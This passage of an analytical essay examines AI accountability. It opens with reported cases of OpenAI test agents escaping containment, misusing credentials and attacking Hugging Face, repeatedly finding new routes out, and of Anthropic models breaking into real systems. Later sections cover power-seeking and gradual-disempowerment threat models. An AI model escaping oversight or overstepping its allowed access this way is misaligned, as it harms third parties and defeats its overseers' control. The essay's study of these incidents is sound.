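In May, agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create material on the site. OpenAI found no connection between this and the July attack, and its report does not make clear whether anyone noticed at the time. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the message board before the attack. OpenAI also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

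The on-call staff who let the test continue are an obvious target for blame, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones. Their decision looks bad now, but other people had decided to run tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had no clear procedure for agents that behaved this way. It has since promised to define which misbehaviour staff must report and who can stop a test.

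### California's complaint

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to Boone's (2026) *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He is also seeking civil penalties. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

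California attributes the attack to OpenAI's decisions and says little about what the agents were after, beyond claiming that such models often take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks. In its complaint, it dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's researchers trace the behaviour to rewards in training, while Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

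The state alleges that OpenAI not only harmed Hugging Face but also endangered the public and misled people about how carefully it ran its tests. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. The complaint attributes that number to OpenAI's own statements to the attorney general's office, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026). The total could include minor escapes as well as serious ones, so it is better evidence of a recurring problem than of 80 disasters.

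California and OpenAI also differ over how OpenAI found out. California says OpenAI itself has said that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI said that its own security alert on July 19 started the investigation, and that it told Hugging Face about the likely connection the next day. In both accounts, the attack was over before OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

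OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI took misalignment seriously and had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. His point about other labs may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it does not help the company argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because it implies that OpenAI knew about the problem too.

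### If the cause had been an ordinary bug

Suppose OpenAI had instead been running a simple backup program, and a programming error had made it copy private files from Hugging Face for two and a half days. Hugging Face would have lost the same data. California could still have argued that OpenAI was careless and had misled the public about its security, and Bonta could have asked for much the same court order.

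With the backup program, though, engineers would look for the faulty line of code and ask who had failed to test it. They would not ask what the program wanted, and there would be no training process to investigate. Once they had corrected the line, they could be fairly confident that the program would not do the same thing again.

OpenAI had less reason for such confidence. After the discovery on July 5, its staff closed the routes that the agents had used and rebuilt the affected service. By July 8, new agents had reached the internet by another route and started another message board. A system that tends to get around obstacles may well look for a new way out when someone blocks the old one, which a backup program doesn't do. The agents' goals matter most here because they change what engineers can infer from a warning. The alert on June 27 was evidence of how the agents would behave when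 they met the next obstacle, whereas an alert about a bug is evidence of a single fault.

The remedy changes for the same reason. OpenAI plans stronger isolation and wider monitoring, which would also help against an ordinary bug. It also plans to penalise such behaviour in training and to intervene in training runs when the behaviour becomes serious. Those two measures would make no sense for a backup program. A court could order better isolation without knowing the agents' motives. But if it ordered nothing else, OpenAI could comply and still have models that kept looking for gaps.

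### Misconfiguration and misalignment at Anthropic

Human error and a model's goals can contribute to the same incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

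Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to the misconfiguration, but it also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Suppose a teacher tells a trainee locksmith that all the houses on a street are empty film sets, but gives him the wrong address. In one house, the trainee notices a warm kettle and a child's coat in the hall, and carries on drilling through the bedroom door. The teacher's mistake explains why he was there, but he should still have stopped. The family can complain about the school both for sending him to the wrong street and for training someone who ignores signs that people live in a house.

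The Claude models had a better excuse than OpenAI's agents, which often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. The difference matters for retraining, because Anthropic has to teach its models to notice when a situation is real, while OpenAI has to teach its models to stop when they already know they should. It does much less to excuse the developers. Anthropic was responsible for both the false description and the internet connection, so it could hardly use the models' confusion as a defence. Like OpenAI, it was also assessing its own models, although it could have reached a more flattering conclusion by blaming the misconfiguration alone.

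### Whether the agents' motives excuse OpenAI

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents' motives support that view, because the agents were pursuing something OpenAI did not want. Those motives matter less to California's central claim, that OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards, because the state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to harm Hugging Face. AB 316 also limits how far a company in California can defend itself by saying its AI acted autonomously.

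The better defence is that nobody could have expected this, but OpenAI had seen alerts that outsiders had not. By July 7, its staff had evidence that agents in this very test would break out of their assigned environment and take over other systems. It was not a large step from OpenAI's own systems to another company's. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the METR investigators published in Planned Obsolescence, is some evidence that even specialists had not predicted the attack. It does sound hard to predict that hundreds of agents would work together, or that some would risk their own scores to help the rest, but OpenAI did not need to predict those details.

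Researchers' findings about motive strengthen this case. The incidents came from a tendency that training had rewarded, so each one made the next more likely. If the agents had attacked Hugging Face because of some freak event, the earlier incidents would have been poor evidence of what was coming. OpenAI also had the staff, records and tools to discover this tendency, so it was in a position to understand the system, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires.

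Still, OpenAI found the pattern by searching old records after the attack, when it knew what to look for. It says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That admission is damaging if OpenAI could have used such a system in July, when it was already monitoring the reasoning of some agents that wrote code for its staff. But OpenAI has improved its methods since then, so the current system's success on a known case doesn't prove that an earlier version would have worked. California will have a stronger argument if it relies on the warnings that staff received.

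The agents' motives therefore support California's case more than they excuse OpenAI, which gives companies a reason to avoid having such motives investigated. Wijk and colleagues worried that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and they acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions about what to write. OpenAI let them investigate voluntarily, and the complaint now repeats the agent counts they published. California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's own investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If companies can choose whether anyone examines their agents' goals, those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse, so lawmakers may have to make such investigations compulsory after a serious incident.

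## Harms in which no system has the wrong goal

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a tendency that OpenAI did not want, and knowing this helped explain the attack and choose remedies. But many harms from AI would continue even if every system did exactly what its principal wanted. An essay in The Conversation names exploitative labour, misappropriated data, ecological damage and authoritarian surveillance among the problems that a focus on alignment misses. One way to test each of these is to ask what would change for the person harmed if the system were perfectly aligned.

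### The people who label the data

Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes how people have to sort and annotate examples by hand before a chatbot can learn to write an autopsy report. Much of this work happens in Kenya. In September 2026, the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations served formal notice on Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centres and digital services worldwide. They accuse its Kenyan subsidiary of violating the basic rights of content moderators and AI workers, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

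Moderators there allegedly spend more than eight hours a day looking at images that are sometimes unbearable, without psychological support. Anthony Kimani of the Data Labelers Association, which represents people who label data for AI, also described heavy surveillance, strict productivity targets and anti-union practices. Teleperformance needs speakers of many languages in one place, so it hires foreigners, who often lack legal status. Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer who heads one of the Kenyan organisations, says emails show the company telling immigration officials that recruits have come for training. Workers are afraid to complain in case the company uses their status against them. Teleperformance did not respond to the reporter, and no court has ruled on the accusations.

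None of this harm results from the finished model's goals. A moderator's work would be the same whether the model she helped to train turned out honest or deceptive, or never went on sale. Alignment work can add to the problem, because a developer that wants a chatbot to recognise and refuse requests for violent material may need someone to read and label examples. Using a model to do the labelling would spare future workers from seeing the material, but they would lose their jobs, and it would not help people who are already ill.

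The workers need enforceable labour law, including medical care, limits on exposure, secure legal status and the freedom to join a union. They also need a way to bring claims against the company with the money. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to guard against serious abuses by their subsidiaries and suppliers. If Teleperformance does not enter mediation within three months of the notice, the organisations can sue in France. This would be the first such case in Europe against a data company over a subsidiary. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that workers are also organising in Kenya. More than 100 former workers there are seeking accountability for their conditions, according to *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa).

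### Books taken without permission

Bartz v. Anthropic comes close to a natural experiment on whether a model's goals matter when a company takes data. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books and scanning the books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

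Anthropic could have trained two identical models, one on pirated copies of books and one on scans of the same books. Both models would have had the same goals, but only the first would have depended on an unlawful act. The wrong was done before training began, so no later change to the model could undo it.

The remedies for this are permission, payment and deletion. The settlement provides payment and deletion for past copying, but it gives authors little control over the future. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys a book can train on it even if the author objects. An author who would have refused permission at any price needs a law requiring consent. Other American judges have been less sure that such training is fair use, so the question is still open.

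### Turbines in Memphis

xAI trained its chatbot, Grok, in a data centre in south Memphis, close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a lot of industrial pollution. The local grid could not supply enough electricity quickly, so the company brought in gas turbines. By spring 2025, environmental campaigners had photographed 35 of them from the air. None had an air permit, on the theory that temporary turbines did not need one. In July 2025, the county health department gave the company a permit for 15.

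Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and can make asthma worse. The amount they emit depends on the turbines, their filters and how long they run. That same summer, Grok looked up its owner's opinions before answering, but this behavior does not affect the air people breathe in Boxtown.

The turbine exhaust is the kind of externality Korinek and Balwit describe, and their idea of social alignment would count it as a harm. But an engineer would have nothing to change in the model's goals. The residents needed a regulator to require permits and filters before the turbines started, and a public hearing where they could object to the site. The exhaust stays mostly in Memphis, while people all over the world can use Grok, so the company's customers have little reason to complain on the residents' behalf.

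### When the use itself is wrong

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police a tool for identifying strangers. For many of the people in its database, accurate matches are a greater worry than the false matches that critics of facial recognition have complained about. A protester who wants to remain anonymous is worse off if the system correctly finds her name. Making the system more accurate, or more faithful to police instructions, would increase the harm.

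In March 2025, a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement that promised the people in the photographs a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at the time. They will therefore be paid more if the surveillance business does well, even if they wanted it to stop. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has, since February 2025, banned systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security camera footage.

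Benefit decisions can go wrong in a similar way, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used automated income averaging to look for people who had received too much in benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was

13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0 = 26,000

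The scheme divided a woman's annual income of A$26,000 by 26 and treated her as having earned A$1,000 each fortnight. It could therefore claim that she had been working while on benefits and owed money back. She then had to find old payslips to prove she owed nothing.

Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, and the system did what the Australian government had asked. The government unlawfully pursued more than 400,000 people for debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation on top of an earlier settlement. Robodebt is a mixed case, because average income was a bad proxy for income in a particular fortnight. But the government could have used the same averages harmlessly, as a reason for an official to look up someone's payslips. The worst harm came from issuing a debt on such weak evidence and leaving the recipient to disprove it.

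A right to contest the decision would have helped if people could use it before they had to pay and an official had the time and authority to cancel the debt. That right would not be enough in Clearview's case, since someone the police have correctly identified has no error to contest. The remedy there is to refuse to build the system or to ban it.

An AI agent might have refused to send unlawful debt notices if its developer had followed O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for law-following AI. But then the agent would be protecting people by not doing what its principal wanted, and someone other than the principal would have to require developers to build it that way.

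### Products that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises almost everyone who debates AI's dangers, including many of AI's critics, for assuming that the products work. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely accused people of unemployment fraud in more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, one of the people accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A facial recognition trial by New York's transport authority reportedly had an error rate of 100%, yet the programme continued.

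The researchers started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Type of failure | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Tasks that cannot be done in principle or in practice | Judging from a face whether someone is a criminal |
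| Engineering failures | Bad design, bad implementation, missing safety features | A fraud detector that treats a missing form as a lie |
| Failures after release | Fragility in new conditions, attacks, unexpected interactions | A diagnostic tool that fails on another hospital's scanner |
| Communication failures | False, exaggerated or misleading claims about what a product can do | An advertised accuracy that nobody has measured |

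The 283 cases show that AI products fail in many different ways. They also suggest that arguing about whether a system has the right values may be premature, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. The cases can't show what proportion of AI products fail, since the researchers selected only cases in which the technology had failed.

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case of the last type against Workado, a company that had advertised a tool as detecting AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the commission, independent tests found the tool was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. A student whose teacher relied on it could be accused of cheating even though the teacher, the company and the software all had the right goal. The commission ordered Workado to stop making accuracy claims it could not support.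 More training data might improve the tool, but the student needs protection from the version on sale now. Proof of performance before sale, honest advertising, and schools that refuse to buy unproven tools would protect her.

Raji and colleagues also used their argument against alignment research. They called fears about losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature", because people who held them assumed that the industry could get systems to carry out clearly stated objectives. That was a reasonable criticism of much discussion in 2022, but it is much weaker now, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. Both problems now exist, since a company can sell a useless cheating detector in the same year that another company's model finds security flaws. General progress also does little for impossible tasks, since even a stronger model can't infer a criminal record from a face if the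 face contains no such information.

The line between a product that doesn't work and one with the wrong goal is also blurred. Raji and colleagues' examples of dysfunction include the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, even though it predicted cost very well. The CoinRun player could count as a failure of robustness, since it failed only once the coin moved. A customer can get a refund without knowing which kind of fault the product had, but an engineer needs to know in order to repair it.

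### Losing influence without an enemy

All these harms are limited in scale, and goals might become important when the stakes are high enough. The best-known argument for an AI catastrophe does depend on AI systems having goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the argument as follows. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, because power is useful for almost any goal. This power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control, which would be a catastrophe. Each of these steps is contested.

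Two newer accounts describe a similar outcome without such a system. One is gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025. They observe that institutions have had to look after people partly because they needed them. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI became cheaper and better than people at most work, people would lose their wages and their say in economic decisions. AI systems would produce more and more of what people read and watch, so ideas could spread even if they were bad for human beings. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' work would have less reason to listen to them, and AI would take over much of its administration. Each change would make the others harder to resist, since people with less money have less political influence to protect what they have left.

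A hypothetical benefits office starts using an AI system to sort claims because this is faster. Later the system recommends decisions, and staff approve nearly all of them. The office then stops replacing staff who leave. After ten years, claimants still have a right of appeal, but nobody in the office knows enough to decide an appeal. Every step saves money, and the system works as intended throughout. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same process for whole countries, in which people keep their votes and formal authority while real power moves elsewhere, even without malice.

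This would be bad, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe. For that label, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires that people lose practical influence over important decisions and permanently lose any realistic way to regain it. The benefits office could still hire and train new staff. A country could do the same as long as somebody could order it, so the theory depends on showing that the ability to give that order would also disappear.

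In the other account, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms build up and interact until society is too fragile to survive a shock it could once have withstood.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Unstable financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what has happened or what to do. Governments struggling with unrest at home fail to cooperate, and regional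 conflicts grow into larger wars. The cyberattack leads to so much harm because of the damage that came before it.

The story shows how the parts could fit together, but not how likely they are to do so. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but the world largely recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that the world couldn't recover from such a shock. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to test the hypothesis with simulations and find ways to recognise when accumulated harm is becoming critical.

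### How close this comes to the ethics field's account

Both accounts bring safety research closer to AI ethics. The causes they describe are surveillance, job losses, concentrated wealth and institutions that people can no longer challenge, all of which ethics researchers were already studying. Kasirzadeh therefore considers it a mistake to treat social and existential risks as separate subjects. The remedies also overlap, since a working right of appeal helps a benefits claimant today and preserves the ability to reverse decisions, which is central to the theory of gradual disempowerment.

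The accounts still mostly describe what happens to humanity or society, while much of AI ethics usually asks which people lose and which gain. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that both accounts describe harms that reinforce one another but leave out most of the ways people might resist, so that in them society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. Jedlička's examples of resistance are the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the Hollywood writers whose union demanded limits on AI in 2023. A single worldwide decline also seems unlikely because countries have different institutions. The European Union's protections for workers, for example, may soften the loss of jobs.

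The Kenyan data workers are a present-day example of such resistance. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and gradual disempowerment is a theory about what happens when employers no longer need workers. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance makes the future harder to predict, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep their influence.

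Another criticism is that these accounts still depend on goals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the convincing versions either need misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. If machines do all the work, the income goes to their human owners. The leaders of the main governments and AI companies would be few enough to coordinate, and aligned AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control. The essay puts the chance of everyone losing power despite aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. That number is a guess, and the essay describes itself as very rough.

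Formal power may give its holders less control than the essay assumes. Britain still collects its taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. An AI system that faithfully served a ministry might follow its targets and procedures more than the minister's wishes. Even if the essay is right that a small group of owners would keep control, most people would lose theirs. Systems that did what their owners wanted would then have caused the concentration of power that ethics researchers have warned about.

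### What capable agents add to weak institutions

Safety researchers can rightly reply that institutions aren't all that matters, because the harm a weak institution allows also depends on whether the system exploits the weakness. Robodebt was a simple calculation that repeated one error hundreds of thousands of times, and lawyers could work out what the error was. It didn't look for ways to stop people appealing. OpenAI's oversight was also weak, but the company's agents kept finding new gaps after staff had closed the old ones.

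The same could apply to the slower processes. If the benefits office that had lost its expert staff used a system with no goal beyond sorting claims, the office could recover once somebody noticed the problem and paid to fix it. A capable agent that had learned to keep its approval rate high might give the few remaining staff misleading summaries, which would be hardest to catch in an office with no experts left to check them. The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's story could come from criminals, a government or an agent pursuing a goal of its own. Any of them would endanger the fragile society, but an agent that adapted to each repair would make recovery much harder.

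Repairing institutions therefore reduces both kinds of danger, but neither it nor work on goals can replace the other. In Memphis, the authorities let a company run dozens of large, noisy turbines for months without a permit, and an AI system's learned goals are far harder to detect than turbines that can be seen from the air.

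## Whether the two fields compete for attention or share problems

Even if both institutions and AI systems' goals need work, researchers may not be able to divide the labour, because attention to one subject may come at the expense of the other. Gebru and colleagues made this charge against the pause letter. The editors of *Nature* agreed in 2023, telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. A House of Lords committee has also warned that fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

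"Distraction" could mean that the public worries less about unfair treatment after hearing about extinction, that researchers choose the wrong subject, that funders move their money, or that lawmakers spend their time on the wrong bill. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

All of them assume that more for one field means less for the other. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that this holds only if the two fields share a fixed pool of attention and resources. Suppose funders spend £100 million a year on the effects of AI, half of it on ethics and half on safety, and alarming news about extinction then raises safety's share to 70%. Funding for ethics drops from £50 million to £30 million if the total stays the same, but rises to £60 million if the news also doubles the total. In the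 second case, ethics has a smaller share of the funding but more money than before.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

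Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings. The third study repeated questions from the first two.

| What people rated | Effect in the first or second study | Effect in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
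| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people still rated as more likely than existential harms.

Only the drop of 0.42 points supports the distraction claim. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after correcting for that many tests, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Such a narrow miss is no reason to ignore the result, but the third study, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply that the true effect is probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, a range that excludes a fall of 0.42.

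The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people worry less about other problems, but they can't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants also gave most of these ratings on separate scales, so they could raise one without lowering another, as in Joo's experiments on blame. And because the control group read nothing, the experiments didn't test the effect of replacing a story about biased hiring with one about extinction, as a newspaper with limited space may do.

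Häggström cites another experiment, by Friedrich, in which people who had first considered safety concerns showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics. This is the opposite of what we would expect if safety concerns distracted people from ethics, though Häggström does not treat the result as conclusive.

### Money and lawmakers' time

We know much less about money. Häggström also describes Erich Grunewald's study of several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the burst of publicity about extinction in spring 2023. These measures rose substantially over the rest of the year. But OpenAI also released GPT-4 that spring, which may have raised interest in every question about AI. Ethics might have gained even more without the talk of extinction.

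The complaint about resources is partly about organisation. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* that ethics researchers say the safety side has been better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Some safety researchers dispute that there is any imbalance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study of the two literatures, although they suspect it may be a main cause of open hostility between the two fields.

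To find out whether the two fields compete for funding, someone would have to follow the same funders for several years and see whether safety grants replaced ethics grants or added to them. A donor who funds safety work to prevent extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research, in which case ethics lost nothing. But a university with one vacant post can't hire both a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher.

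Lawmakers' time is more nearly fixed, but the evidence about policy is also thin. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. The review treats the effect on regulators as an open question. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller complain that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, and that UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics don't address long-term catastrophe. These documents suggest that the academic division has spread to policy. They don't show that one subject displaced the other, since a safety report might not have covered bias in hiring anyway.

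Researchers in the two fields sometimes want different policies, and more attention for both fields would not resolve the conflict. Keeping the weights of a powerful model secret makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but it also lets the company control who can use the model and at what price. Some of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined recommend staged release to limit misuse, while others present open weights as protection against a company changing its strategy. A legislature voting on whether to allow the release of weights can't fully achieve both aims.

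### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller's study is relevant to the claim about research effort. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 that were mainly about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. The similar counts for safety and ethics don't show that the fields are the same size, because two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics and a lot of safety research appears outside conferences.

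They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers, and found that 83.1% were within one field. Roughly half would have been if safety and ethics authors had picked partners at random, so the two groups do mostly work separately.

However, 51% of these authors had work that matched keywords from both fields, and the headline figure has no separate category for them. The published percentages (73.5% for safety, 68.2% for ethics and 83.1% overall) are consistent only if every collaboration counted was between two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. The calculation must therefore have left the mixed authors out or assigned them to a side. Describing the fields as two separate groups leaves out about half of the regular authors, although matching both sets of keywords doesn't prove that someone combines the fields in any depth.

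The evidence that cross-field contact depends on a few people is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of these connections. (Their abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the detailed results concern authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So almost all of the concentration comes from a few very prolific people in the network, and would exist without any divide between the fields.

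The gap also looks smaller when longer chains of co-authors are counted. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected that closely, so by this measure ethics researchers were more cut off from one another than from safety researchers.

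### What happens when papers engage with the other field

People who never write together may still read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for signs of this in 3,555 papers published or posted by July 2025. Half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest came from an existing collection of safety papers and the websites of 35 safety labs and researchers.

GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and on how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high, which gave four types of paper. "Critical bridging" papers scored high on both measures. "Radical confrontation" papers engaged with the other field only to reject its approach. "Compartmentalized coexistence" papers set the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing the other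 field's arguments. The rest scored low on both measures.

That last group, which the researchers call disengagement, made up 95.4% of the papers. The remaining 163 were split between coexistence (72), bridging (59) and confrontation (32).

The researchers checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. Their initial agreement with it was modest (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are therefore not an independent test of the model. The exact counts for the rare types could easily be wrong, but only a very large error would change the finding that most papers don't engage.

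"Disengagement" also sounds more deliberate than it often is. A researcher who measures bias in credit scoring may never mention alignment simply because she is studying something else. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers did refer to the other field, though usually in passing.

When papers do engage, they meet most often over value alignment. The table shows how many papers of each type dealt with three subjects.

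| Type of paper | Number | Learning preferences and rewards | Moral reasoning | Resisting attacks and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 3,373 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Bridging | 59 | 25% | 31% | 0% |
| Confrontation | 32 | 38% | 31% | 0% |

The bridging papers apply a safety method, such as a reward model, to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. The confrontation papers object to this and ask whether anyone can combine disputed values into one training target.

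The earlier example of the degrading joke suggests that both have a point. A better training method can protect the minority, but it can't legitimize the choice of which groups to protect. Smart and colleagues found that most alignment papers don't specify whose values they refer to, which gives the objectors another reason for suspicion.

The zeros in the last column are a missed opportunity, because protecting a model against attacks or toxic language can make it unfair. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote research which found that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased models against marginalised groups, much as the training data filters described earlier removed a disproportionate amount of African American English. A safety team could introduce such a bias without noticing, and a fairness team could remove it without checking whether the model had become easier to attack.

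Researchers in both fields also question whether tests of AI systems measure what they are meant to. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe built to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a "not". About three quarters of the engaging papers from each field raised worries of this kind, according to a second language model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Nobody checked its coding independently, so the figure is only a rough guide. The shared worry matters for accountability because a regulator who relies on a test of a system's goals needs to know that the test measures goals.

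### Reasons to join forces

In the published version of the chapter, Häggström (2026) argues that the conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings, above all the belief that the two fields share a fixed pool of attention. In the earlier preprint, Häggström, who admits to leaning towards safety, had expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found that nearly all such calls came from the ethics side. The literature study offers some support for this finding, since it classed 1.48% of ethics papers (about 26) and 0.34% of safety papers (about six) as confrontational. These counts are small, however, and an established, well-funded field like safety has less need to complain about its rival.

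Häggström argues that ethics researchers rarely offer good arguments against existential risk, and therefore suggests that they dismiss it for psychological reasons. The "typical example" is a panel debate in which Häggström took part, and that is a poor basis for judging a whole field. Raji and colleagues, for instance, gave a substantive reason for doubt when they argued that many AI products didn't work.

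Bristow and colleagues are more even-handed. They think the two camps are largely stereotypes, and that sorting people into them makes unexpected agreement harder to notice. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are misleading, because problems such as discrimination will be around for a long time and the dangers called long-term could arrive within a decade. Both sides want regulation, distrust companies' promises, and worry that today's design mistakes will be hard to reverse.

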